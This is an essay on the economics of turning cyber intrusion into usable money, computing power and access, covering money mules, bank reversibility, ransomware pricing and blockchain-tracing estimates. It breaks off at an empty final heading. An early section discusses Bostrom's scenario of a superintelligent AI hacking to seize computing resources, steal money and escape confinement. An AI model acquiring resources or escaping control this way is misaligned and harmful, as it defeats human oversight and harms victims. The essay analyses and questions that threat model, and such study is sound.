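# Turning cyber intrusion skill into money, computing power and access

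## What lies between breaking into a computer and having something to spend?

Intrusion means gaining use of a computer, account or network without permission. Some intruders spy or sabotage, but many want to profit. The best-documented ways to profit are stealing from bank accounts, stealing cryptocurrency, hijacking computers for their processing power, and using ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for the key. In all of these, the break-in is an early step. An intruder who has seen a bank balance, copied a clinic's files or taken over a server does not yet have anything that a landlord or a cloud computing company will accept as payment.

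At that point, the intruder lacks a fungible resource, meaning something, such as money, that can be exchanged for most other things. A stolen medical record is not fungible. Criminals and investigators call the steps that turn stolen value into money the thief can spend "cash-out". It overlaps with laundering, which is moving the proceeds to hide where they came from.

### Money, computing power and access

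Many intrusions use credentials, the passwords, codes and digital keys that identify users to a computer. A thief who logs in to a bank's website with a customer's password is hard to tell apart from the customer. But the thief still has to move the money through the bank, which keeps the ledger and can delay or reverse many transfers. The bank also usually knows who owns the receiving account, because it checks its customers' identities (known as KYC, for "know your customer").

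Cryptocurrency removes some of those obstacles. Bitcoin, the oldest and best known, is digital money recorded on a public ledger, the blockchain, which is held on many computers. Each entry moves an amount from one address (roughly an account number) to another, and only someone with the sending address's private key, a long secret number, can authorise the transfer. A wallet is the software or device that stores the keys. Because no bank can reverse a transfer, stealing a private key is much closer to stealing money than stealing a bank password is.

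The thief still has to spend the coins, which usually means going through an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Many exchanges run identity checks and can freeze a customer's account. Customers often leave their coins in wallets run by the exchange, which holds the key while the customer decides what happens to the coins. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero, 2023) calls this double ownership. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze them too. The blockchain-tracing firm Chainalysis, in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), put stablecoins at 63% of illicit transaction volume, so a company could now freeze a good deal of criminal money.

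An intruder may want computing power or access, as well as or instead of money. The operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, can skip cash-out by putting the machines to work directly, for instance by mining cryptocurrency on them (cryptojacking). How useful the machines are then depends on whether they suit the job and how long their owners take to notice. Access earns nothing until someone uses or buys it, but an intruder may be able to use a foothold in one company's network to get into another's, or sell it to a criminal who knows what to do with it.

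### Two claims about hacking

How easily intrusion turns into resources matters to an argument about AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how an AI system far more capable than people might come to control the world, and picked out six skills that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking (finding and exploiting security flaws), technology research, and economically productive work. He wrote that a system skilled at hacking could take computing resources over the Internet, escape from confinement, steal money, and hijack infrastructure or military robots.

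Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 8*, her summary of the chapter for an online reading group, that Bostrom counted a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He also allowed for ways of getting money other than theft. He thought a system with one such skill could often use it to acquire others, and that better cybersecurity might slow the theft of digital assets. If the system needed human help, he expected that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough for the preparatory stage.

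In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued that stolen passwords are not what limits theft from bank accounts. Part of their evidence was that sellers on underground markets offered bank credentials for pennies, or fractions of a penny, per dollar of account balance. It is hard to see why anyone would do that if the person who stole the password could simply empty the account. They argued that thieves are instead short of money mules, people who receive the stolen funds in their own bank accounts and pass them on. Florêncio and Herley limited this argument to the accounts of US consumers and expressly declined to generalise from it.

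The two claims do not directly conflict, because the economists were describing ordinary thieves and one kind of loot, while Bostrom was describing a system that outclasses everyone. Such a system, if it existed, would presumably be good at recruiting mules too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, questioned Bostrom's argument more generally, saying that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. His example was that an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over it. The economists' point is narrower and easier to test, and it applies most to an intruder, human or machine, who is much better than others at breaking in but not much better at everything that follows.

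### An accounting of yield

A simple sum keeps the break-in apart from what comes after it:

**net yield = N × p × V × r × (1 − f) − C − L**

The figures in the right-hand column below are for an invented case and only show how the terms combine.

| Term | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of attempts | 1,000 |
| p | chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% |
| V | average face value per success: the nominal worth of what the intruder reaches, before any attempt to use it | $500,000 |
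| r | realised share: the fraction of face value that the intruder actually obtains, after refusals, reversals and freezes | 10% |
| f | share of the takings that goes to intermediaries | 40% |
| C | running costs | not set |
| L | expected losses from seizure and arrest | not set |

If 2% of a thousand attempts succeed, and each of the 20 successes yields $500,000 of face value, the total is $10 million. Headlines are most likely to report this figure. The intruder turns it into $1 million of actual money, a tenth of the face value, and intermediaries keep $400,000 of that. This leaves the intruder $600,000, or six cents per dollar of face value, before running costs and expected losses.

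Suppose the intruder becomes far more skilled, makes 3,000 attempts instead of 1,000, and succeeds in 6% of them. Successes rise from 20 to 180 and face value from $10 million to $90 million. If r holds at 10%, the yield before costs also rises ninefold, to $5.4 million. But if the mules and launderers can move only $1 million in the period, however much arrives, r drops to about 1.1%, the yield stays at $600,000, and the intruder has paid for 2,000 extra attempts. In general, if the capacity for cash-out is K, the sum realised is the smaller of N × p × V × r and K, so once it reaches K, more skill at breaking in adds nothing to it.

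Real limits are usually more gradual. Intermediaries in short supply may charge more, which raises f, and larger thefts may draw more police attention, which raises L. Skill can also help after the break-in, for example if a faster thief moves the money before anyone freezes it. Raising r from 10% to 20% doubles the yield with no additional break-ins. The argument therefore depends more on the size of r, and on whether it holds as N and p grow, than on how many systems an intruder can enter.

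Because r is a share of value, it can be very different from the share of attacks that pay. Suppose 19 successful break-ins reach $100,000 each and pay in full, while a twentieth reaches $8.1 million and the bank freezes all of it. Then 95% of the break-ins have paid, but r is only 19%.

The same accounting fits computing power if V is the rental price of the machine time and r is the share of that time that goes to useful work before the owner shuts the intruder out. Access can be valued at its sale price. If the intruder keeps it, it earns nothing directly but raises N, p or V in the next round.

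### How people arrive at the figures, and where they go wrong

Criminals do not publish their accounts, so all of these terms are estimates. Much of the evidence about cryptocurrency comes from tracing payments on the blockchain. A researcher starts with a few "seed" addresses known to have received victims' payments, collected from sources such as ransom notes or scam websites. The researcher then looks for other addresses under the same control and adds up the deposits. Researchers usually assume that addresses that jointly fund a transaction have the same owner, because the keys to all of them had to sign it.

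Estimates of ransomware income will be too low if researchers miss some of the payment addresses. Gomez and colleagues could measure this error for DeadBolt, a ransomware strain that appeared in 2022 and attacked network storage devices. When a victim paid, DeadBolt's operators posted the decryption key on the blockchain from a handful of reused addresses. By following those postings, the researchers found what may be nearly all the payments, worth $2.47 million. The addresses visible to two Internet scanning services would have led them to only about $63,000, less than 3% of that total. DeadBolt was also comparatively easy to track, since researchers had only one seed address for the typical group in their data.

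Tracing can also greatly overestimate revenue. Five earlier studies of CryptoLocker, an older ransomware strain, had put its revenue between $310,000 and $1.1 million. When Gomez and colleagues applied the common-owner rule to the four seeds from one of those studies, with no further checks, they got $26 billion. One seed was a customer's wallet at an exchange, so the rule had included deposits by the exchange's other customers, and another seed belonged to a huge, erroneous cluster. Removing both clusters brought the figure down to $11.9 million, and counting only deposits of the right size and date brought it to $313,000. It is therefore fair to say that careful tracing gives a lower bound, but the method itself doesn't guarantee one.

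Commercial tracing firms have revised their totals upward, often by a lot. Chainalysis calls its figures lower bounds and revises them as it identifies more addresses; Gizmodo reported Chainalysis's later correction for 2024. Its competitor TRM Labs has also revised its totals upward, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. Ransomware totals have changed less, judging by the revision in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

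| Estimate | First published | Revised | Change | Source of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, all illicit cryptocurrency, 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | +90% | *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* |
| Chainalysis, all illicit cryptocurrency, 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | +40% | Gizmodo |
| TRM Labs, all illicit cryptocurrency, 2023 | $34.8 billion | over $58 billion | +67% or more | Infosecurity Magazine |
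| Chainalysis, ransomware payments, 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | +10% | The Record |

The first total published for the latest year therefore tends to be too low. Chainalysis's first total for 2024 showed a fall in crime from the year before, but the firm warned that the fall would probably disappear, and it did. Reported rises also need caution. In *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* (2026), TRM Labs attributed part of the jump in illicit flows to $158 billion in 2025 to its better identification of criminal addresses.

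These totals are also a poor guide to intrusion. In Chainalysis's first count for 2024, stolen funds ($2.2 billion) and ransomware (about $0.8 billion) made up about 7% of the total. The firm's total rose to at least $154 billion in 2025, and the increase came largely from sanctioned entities.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), a second paper by Florêncio and Herley, describes a different weakness in surveys. Losses are rare and very uneven, so one or two people's answers can account for almost the whole estimate. If 1,000 respondents represent a population of 200 million, each dollar reported adds $200,000 to the estimate, and one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. Exaggerations do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no upper limit. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, analysts discarded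 two answers out of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the estimate.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody should put any faith in the cybercrime surveys then available. That conclusion is now 15 years old and may not hold for every later survey. They suggested checking whether a survey's authors report the median (the middle answer) as well as the average, since a single wild claim hardly moves a median.

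But medians also depend on which payments are counted. The security company Sophos (2026) reports a median ransomware payment of $769,000 from its survey of organisations, while Chainalysis's median for 2025, based on blockchain data, is $59,565, according to The Record. Both figures may be correct, because Chainalysis counts the payments it can trace, including those to strains that typically collect less than $1,000 from each victim. Using the Sophos figure in the formula instead of the Chainalysis one would make ransomware look thirteen times as lucrative per payment.

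Sophos sells protection against attacks, and Chainalysis sells tracing tools to the police and others, as its report mentions. These commercial interests are a reason to prefer figures whose methods can be checked, and to give more weight to findings that run against the seller's interest, such as Chainalysis's report that ransomware payments fell by 35% in 2024. The companies' other figures may still be accurate, and often no alternatives are available.

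Even a perfect tracing total would give only N × p × V × r, the money that reached the criminals' addresses. Gomez and colleagues call this revenue because nobody knows what expenses to subtract to get net yield. Damage figures are even further from net yield. The ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion of economic harm, The Record reported, about three times what Chainalysis had traced to all ransomware criminals in the same year.

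## Why is a stolen bank password worth so little?

A thief with someone's bank password can transfer that person's money, but the bank can often reverse the transfer once the customer complains. Florêncio and Herley based their argument about scarce money mules on this difference between sending money and keeping it, starting with a US rule about who pays for fraud.

The Federal Reserve's Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most US banks have promised to refund the full amount. The protection applies even if the customer was careless. Florêncio and Herley explain in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that a customer who wrote the PIN on the card still loses no more than $50 if she reports the theft within two days.

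The guarantee leaves banks open to a fraud that requires no hacking. A customer could move her savings to another account she secretly controls, blame a thief, and demand the money back. If untraceable, irreversible transfers were easy to make, any account holder could double her savings this way. Since banks offer the guarantee and stay in business, Florêncio and Herley inferred that such transfers are hard to make.

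Florêncio and Herley assumed that banks kept transfers reversible when they needed only a password. They inferred this from the banks' incentives and had not inspected the banks' systems, but the rules of the time were consistent with it. Regulation E applied to those transfers but not to sending cash by Western Union or buying a cashier's cheque. Those payments cannot be reversed, and a customer had to make them in person, show identification and sign.

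A thief who wanted to receive the money in accounts under false names had to show US banks a government identity document and visit a branch, and the banks quickly froze accounts that received stolen funds. Even a thief who got five transfers through each account would need a new account for every five passwords. Stealing small amounts does not help much either. To take $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10, with a 50% chance that nobody notices any of them, the thief must keep the chance of discovery on each transfer below 0.07%.

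### How the mule turns one kind of payment into another

So the thief finds someone who already has an account. The mule has often answered an advertisement for work at home and believes that the job, perhaps as a "clearing agent" for a foreign firm, is real. The thief sends the mule money from the victim's account, which the banks can reverse. The mule then forwards it by a method they cannot reverse, minus a commission. Having authorised that second payment in person, the mule cannot disown it. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a $9,000 transfer with a 10% commission:

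| | Before anyone notices | After the bank refunds the victim and reverses the first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

In effect, the thief steals from the mule, who loses exactly what the thief gains, while the victim gets the money back after a few days.

Many mules are too poor to repay the money they owe, which leaves a bank with the loss. Florêncio and Herley thought that banks probably recover about 30% from mules, a figure they took from a 2007 report to Congress on fraudulent cheques. If that is right, banks bear most of the loss, though this doesn't change how much the thief gets.

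The thief is limited by how many mules there are and how much each can move before a bank becomes suspicious. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. Passwords were far easier to get. Researchers who watched one botnet, Torpig, for ten days saw it collect 8,310 bank passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using a year's passwords would have taken about 300,000 mules.

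Cisco suggested in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. If each of those accounts held $5,000, they would hold $50 million in total, and one mule moving $10,000 would turn 0.02% of it into cash. Stealing another 10,000 passwords would halve that share and earn the thief nothing more. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud, and that the effective way to reduce fraud was to make mules harder to recruit.

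### Prices and targets

Florêncio and Herley's best-known evidence is the price of stolen credentials. One study they cite found sellers asking $500 for credentials to accounts holding $10 million. The security company Symantec counted offers totalling $163 million for accounts it valued at $5.3 billion, about three cents per dollar. Even at five cents per dollar, which Florêncio and Herley treated as a loose upper bound, the password thief would give up 95% of the money to whoever could get it out.

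These were asking prices, though. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of an observed sale, and they warned that many sellers were probably lying about what they had. They had suggested in earlier work that prices might also be low because buyers who cannot tell honest sellers from cheats will pay little to either. They argued in the companion paper that this distrust does not reduce what a working password is worth to the person who stole it. That seems right, but it also means we can't judge from a low price how scarce mules are. Better evidence of scarcity is that thieves offer passwords for sale at all, rather than emptying the accounts themselves.

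The companion paper has evidence that doesn't depend on prices. Phishers use fake messages and websites to trick people into giving up their passwords, and they have to choose which company to imitate. Fidelity, an investment company, managed $1.3 trillion in 2007, yet it and three other financial firms of similar size together attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. PayPal, which handled only $12 billion in transactions, was the target of 40% of phishing sites.

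Phishers seem to have preferred PayPal to Fidelity because they could get money out of it, even though PayPal held less. PayPal existed to let strangers send each other money, while Fidelity mostly held savings that rarely moved. Better login security does not explain the difference, since PayPal offered its customers a second login check and Fidelity did not.

This is good evidence that getting money out was the hard part, but it does not show that mules were the reason. Florêncio and Herley named the banks' fraud detection as another possible reason. The two explanations are hard to separate because better detection uses up mules faster.

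The supply of mules isn't fixed either. SecurityWeek's trade column *Inside the The Mule Network* also calls mules the bottleneck, but it describes considerable effort to recruit more. Recruiters sent out convincing employment contracts, ran separate operations in different countries and languages, and bought software for managing their "employees". A gang that can recruit by email from another continent can probably find more mules by spending more on recruitment.

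### The small-business objection

Krebs objected that the main victims of bank credential theft were small and medium-sized businesses, which Regulation E does not protect. The security blogger jabenninghoff largely agreed with him in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, and added that Florêncio and Herley had misrepresented the problem by citing business thefts that banks had reversed and leaving out losses that the banks had not reversed.

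The examples look favourable to the argument. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from Krebs's reporting, in which criminals took about $5.0 million and banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million, or 79%. These five cases don't establish a typical rate, and the victims still lost about $1 million in total, an average of roughly $206,000 each.

That average is also much higher than the amount per theft the paper assumed when estimating how much thieves could make from small businesses. Florêncio and Herley assumed that thieves robbed 1% of the 1.25 million US businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees each year and took $10,000 from each, for a total of $125 million a year. If thieves instead kept the $206,000 average each time, the same 12,500 thefts would bring in about $2.6 billion. But moving that much at $10,000 per mule would take more than 250,000 mules a year, so the larger figure is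 only plausible if mules are plentiful or can each handle much more.

The objection therefore shows that victims can lose money, at least when they are businesses, as Florêncio and Herley had briefly acknowledged. It does less to weaken the argument about the bottleneck, because a thief who steals a company's password still needs accounts to receive the money, and banks sometimes reversed most of a theft even when the law did not require them to refund the customer.

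The inference from Regulation E is weaker when a bank does not have to cover the loss, because the bank then has less reason to make sure it can reverse the payment. This is a bigger problem for the later, broader version of the argument. In the conference talk *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, Herley (2012) included small businesses when he dismissed stories of criminals extracting money effortlessly.

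### How few banks handled the money from spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied a related trade, spam, by buying things from it. They wanted to know which part of the business would be hardest to replace if someone shut it down. They looked at junk email, much of it sent from botnets, that advertised medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software.

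Between August and October 2010, researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, using feeds from anti-spam companies and other partners as well as bots they ran in a controlled environment. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped pages with similar content. They used these groups to link about 69,000 domain names to just 45 sales programmes, the businesses that ran the online shops and paid spammers a commission.

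The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a separate prepaid Visa card for each order. Of these, 76 reached authorisation and 56 settled, and 49 of those 56 products arrived. The card issuer also supplied the transaction records, so the researchers could see which bank had accepted each payment on the seller's behalf.

Only 13 banks appeared in the records. When the researchers weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods.

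Concentration mattered because sellers could not easily switch banks. Spammers could buy a new domain name for less than a dollar and rent a server for as little as $30 a month. But a seller who lost a bank needed another one willing to take high-risk business, along with the approval of the card network and a payment processor, which usually took days or weeks. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Several programmes changed banks during that time, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not seen before.

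Levchenko and colleagues suggested that US banks could refuse to settle certain card payments with the banks that served spammers. They thought a modest number of test purchases could update a blacklist of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones. The study did not test how sellers would respond.

The study shows that spammers had plenty of cheap technical resources but very few ways into the banking system. The same may be true of thieves, but the study is not direct evidence about mules or stolen passwords, because spammers' customers paid willingly. A large enough theft can also justify a lot of trouble to find a way in.

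### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, intruders got control of payments from an account that Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The account usually held more than $1 billion. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed in its lawsuit against the Philippine bank RCBC and others, attributes the intrusion to North Korean hackers. The complaint is detailed, but it presents one side of the dispute.

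The hackers had been inside Bangladesh Bank's network since at least March 2015. On 4 February 2016 they used its connection to SWIFT, the messaging network that carries payment orders between banks, to send 36 orders to the New York Fed. The Fed rejected 35 of them because the details of an intermediary bank were missing. The hackers added the details and resent 34, forgetting one. Together with the one order that was not rejected, that made 35 usable orders. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2020) also counts 35 and puts their value at $951 million.

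Only five of these payments left New York. One, for $20 million, went to Sri Lanka, where bank staff noticed the payment's unusual size and the misspelling "Fundation" in the recipient's name, and sent the money back. The other four, totaling $81 million, went to accounts at one RCBC branch in Manila.

| | Amount | Share of the sum ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | $951 million | 100% |
| Blocked before payment | $850 million | 89% |
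| Sent to Sri Lanka and returned | $20 million | 2% |
| Paid into accounts in Manila | $81 million | 9% |
| Recovered from Manila | $15 million | 2% |
| Not recovered | $66 million | 7% |

The realised share is about 7% if face value is the total that the hackers ordered transferred. But nearly all the failures came before the money reached Manila. The thieves and their intermediaries kept about 81% of the $81 million that arrived there.

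The preparations in Manila help explain this. According to PCIJ, someone had opened the four accounts in fictitious names in May 2015, and nobody used them until the stolen money arrived. A remittance company called Philrem converted most of the funds into pesos. About $29 million went to the company behind the Solaire casino and $21 million to the operator of another casino, while a junket operator, who brings wealthy gamblers to casinos, received most of the rest in cash.

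The thieves had also struck as the weekend began in Bangladesh, just before a public holiday in the Philippines. RCBC froze the accounts on 9 February, but a bank employee later told a Senate inquiry that withdrawals continued after the freeze order. Fortune (2016) reported from the inquiry that casinos were then outside Philippine anti-money-laundering law and that bank secrecy was strict.

It is much less clear how much the hackers themselves received. Philrem admitted to earning about $209,000, roughly a quarter of 1% of what passed through it. One casino junket operator told the Senate he had received $35 million, of which he returned only $15 million, according to The Daily Star's *Philippine central bank ordered to return recovered money to Bangladesh*. Nobody has established how the remaining money was divided, so f, the intermediaries' share in the formula, could be small or very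 large. The running costs covered at least eleven months inside the network.

The intermediaries also faced most of the known legal consequences. A Philippine court convicted the RCBC branch manager of money laundering in 2019, and the country's central bank fined RCBC a billion pesos. Prosecutors dropped the case against two junket operators because they could not prove that the men knew where the money came from.

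Bangladesh is still trying to get the rest back. In September 2025 a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC (The Financial Express, *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank*, 2025). But in November 2026 the news site bdnews24 still put the missing sum at $66.4 million, in a story about the hundredth postponement of the police report on the theft.

The theft fits the argument that getting money out is harder than getting in, since the hackers controlled the orders for $951 million and most of it never moved. It fits the idea of a mule shortage less well. Ordinary mules would have needed more than 8,100 transfers of just under $10,000 each to carry $81 million, but the hackers moved it in a few days through four accounts at a cooperative branch. Thieves who can recruit or deceive one well-placed person in a bank may not need thousands of jobseekers as mules.

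### When the victim sends the money

Business email compromise works without the bank password. The criminal breaks into a company's email account, or imitates one, and poses as a supplier, a manager or a lawyer with new payment instructions. The victim then logs in and sends the money. The bank is dealing with its real customer, who wants the payment to go through, so the criminal doesn't have to pass as the customer the way a password thief does. Regulation E's protection against unauthorised transfers does not help, because the victim authorised the payment.

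Business email compromise causes much larger reported losses than account takeover, in which the criminal gets into the victim's account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 24,768 cases of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per case. It counts about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $360 million. These figures may exaggerate the gap, since consumers whose banks have already refunded them have little reason to file a complaint.

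A criminal who gets past the sending bank by deception still needs an account to receive the money, and the receiving bank can freeze it. An FBI team asks banks to make these freezes, and if the money has already moved to a second account, the team follows it there. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%.

That rate covers account takeovers, technical-support scams and other frauds as well as business email compromise, and a freeze does not guarantee that the victim gets the money back. More importantly, the rate applies only to cases that the team took up. The $679 million is equivalent to about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the centre that year. A victim who quickly notices and reports a bank transfer has a reasonable chance of stopping it, but most of the money people report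 losing never goes through this process.

An FBI case shows how criminals use mules, and how reusing one can make a theft easier to stop. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri followed false instructions and wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom the criminals had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI got the account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank raised the alarm and the sending bank recalled the wire.

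AI can already help with the deception. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI attributed more than $30 million of the 2025 losses from business email compromise to attacks that used AI-generated emails and cloned voices. That is about 1% of those losses, but the bureau said its AI figures could be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write an email.

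### Faster payments and easier accounts

Florêncio and Herley described a banking system in which there was time to reverse a transfer made with only a password. Many countries now have instant payment systems, which deliver money within seconds and usually treat the payment as final. According to Bangladesh Bank's complaint, Fedwire, the system for large payments between US banks, has the same problem because transfers often arrive at once and are final when sent.

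A bank that offers consumers instant payments and still has to refund victims of theft can no longer rely on taking the money back. It has to spot the fraud before it pays, or absorb the loss. Florêncio and Herley infer from the refund guarantee that payments are reversible. That inference doesn't hold in this case, although the bank has as strong a motive as ever to stop the thief.

Their argument also assumed that accounts were hard to open under a false name. Even then, some criminals got round the checks. SecurityWeek described accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas and opened accounts with fake passports, and the thieves in Manila used accounts in the names of four fictitious customers. Many banks now let customers open accounts online. A thief who can get past an online identity check can create receiving accounts instead of recruiting people who have them, so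 the number of willing or gullible mules matters less.

Cisco's ratio of 10,000 credentials to one mule is 16 years old, and at least some gangs no longer seem so short of accounts to receive stolen money. The FBI reports that a single account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. Still, victims reported losing $360 million to account takeover in 2025, which would amount to about 36,000 transfers at the old rate of about $10,000 each. Using the passwords that Torpig alone was collecting would have taken about eight times as many transfers.

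## How much does ransomware earn, and what limits it?

Ransomware criminals avoid most of the trouble bank thieves have getting money out, because the victim sends it. A clinic's appointment records have little resale value, but the clinic may be unable to treat patients without them, so a criminal who encrypts the records can sell the clinic the key. The clinic passes its own bank's checks, buys cryptocurrency and sends it to an address the criminal controls. No bank can reverse the cryptocurrency transfer. The criminal still has to spend the coins, but doesn't need a money mule to receive them.

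The criminal does need the victim to agree, though, and most victims now refuse.

Many groups also use data extortion, demanding payment for not publishing stolen data, whether or not they also encrypt the victim's files. If the criminals have only copied the files, the victim still has them and is paying for a promise not to publish them. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, points out in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that a victim can test a decryption key immediately but cannot check whether the criminals have deleted the stolen data.

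### How criminals set the price

*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) reduces the victim's decision to one number, v, the most that the victim would pay. Someone who values her files at $500 and trusts the criminals to return them has v = $500. Someone who values hers at $1,000 but doesn't expect to get them back may have v = 0. If p is the ransom demanded from each victim, the criminals' profit is

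**profit = sum of (p − c) over all victims with p ≤ v, minus F**

where c is the cost of handling a payment and F is the fixed cost of the operation.

A ransomware group that charges every victim the same price earns less than it could. Suppose ten victims would pay up to $50,000, four would pay up to $200,000 and one would pay up to $600,000. The best single price is $200,000, which five victims would pay, for a total of $1 million. Charging each victim its maximum would bring in $1.9 million.

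Older strains such as CryptoLocker charged a uniform price. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues describe how later groups vary the price. Some offer a menu, with separate prices for the decryption key, for keeping the data private and for an explanation of how the attackers got in. Others look up the victim's revenue or search its files for an insurance policy. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) cites an analysis of the Conti group's negotiations that also found criminals using public information to judge what victims could afford.

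Ransom demands rise with the victim's revenue. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), organisations with revenue under $50 million reported a median demand of $140,000, compared with $5.7 million for those above $5 billion.

Meurs and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in 382 attacks recorded by the Dutch police and an incident response firm, which helps victims recover. Victims with 1% more revenue paid only 0.12% more ransom, so a company with ten times the revenue would pay about a third more. This estimate holds other factors constant, while the Sophos figures are simple medians. Insurance and data theft mattered more than revenue. Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid 2.8 times as much as those without, and those whose data the criminals had copied paid 5.5 times as much as those whose data they had not, although the paper elsewhere gives these figures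 as 2.7 and 4.4. According to the University of Twente, where several of the researchers worked, neither factor made victims more likely to pay.

The cost of downtime may predict the ransom better than company size does. In Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*, which covers the last quarter of 2025, company size was not a reliable predictor, and the largest payments came mostly from victims who could not get their systems running again any other way.

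*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) explains that criminals can only guess at v, so they often start with a high demand and bargain. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studied 237 negotiation chats. None of the 43 victims who exchanged ten or fewer messages paid, compared with about 45% of those who exchanged more than 100.

If we take the opening demand as face value, we can also use these chats to roughly estimate the realised share. For the four groups with the most chats, we calculated the totals below by multiplying the average demand by the number of demands, and the average payment by the number of payments.

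| Group | Chats | Victims who paid | Total demanded | Total paid | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akira | 61 | 33% | $39 million | $5.1 million | 13% |
| REvil | 20 | 35% | $44 million | $2.4 million | 6% |
| Conti | 32 | 31% | $238 million | $2.2 million | 1% |
| LockBit 3.0 | 45 | 7% | $238 million | $0.1 million | 0.05% |

Akira, REvil and Conti persuaded about the same share of victims to pay, but the share of the demanded money they collected differed by more than a factor of ten, mostly because Conti demanded so much. Unlike a bank balance, the face value of a ransom is whatever the criminal chooses to demand. The ransomware groups published the chats themselves and had more reason to do so when a negotiation failed, so the real shares may be higher.

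In a separate set of 481 Dutch cases, Meurs and colleagues found that victims paid more often after a high opening demand followed by a discount than after a low, fixed demand. They attribute this mainly to selection, since criminals bargain with victims who have more to lose, and victims who keep negotiating tend to lack good backups. The finding therefore doesn't show that raising the price makes any particular victim more willing to pay.

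### More attacks, less money

Chainalysis puts ransomware payments at about $1.25 billion for 2023, $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. The 2025 figure comes from its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The firm expects later discoveries to raise it to about $900 million, which would be roughly level with 2024 but still well below 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* also puts the 2025 total somewhat below those for 2020 and 2021.

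The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, found a similar fall in 2024 by a different method, using reports that banks and other financial companies must file. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) shows reported payments dropping from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek, while the number of incidents hardly changed.

Ransomware groups name victims on leak sites and threaten to publish their data. The number of victims they claimed on these sites rose by 50% in 2025, to roughly 8,000. The 2025 total of $820 million works out to just over $100,000 per claimed victim, about 39% less than in 2024, or 33% less if the total reaches $900 million.

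This average is a poor guide to what a ransomware group will earn from its next break-in. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid. If that rate applied to all 8,000 victims, those who paid would have paid an average of about $366,000. The median payment was only about $60,000, so a small number of large payments must account for much of the total.

The two numbers in the division also cover different victims. Groups often remove paying victims from their sites or never list them, which makes the average too high. Some claims are also false, which makes it too low. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied them from other groups' sites. Neither number includes break-ins that defenders stopped before any demand.

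The 28% figure also needs caution. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier rates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. A fall of more than half in one year would be remarkable, and Coveware's rate was already between 25% and 36% throughout 2024. Chainalysis calls 28% "potentially" a record low and doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. It seems safer to conclude that the rate fell than to rely on the size of the fall.

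### Why the payment figures disagree

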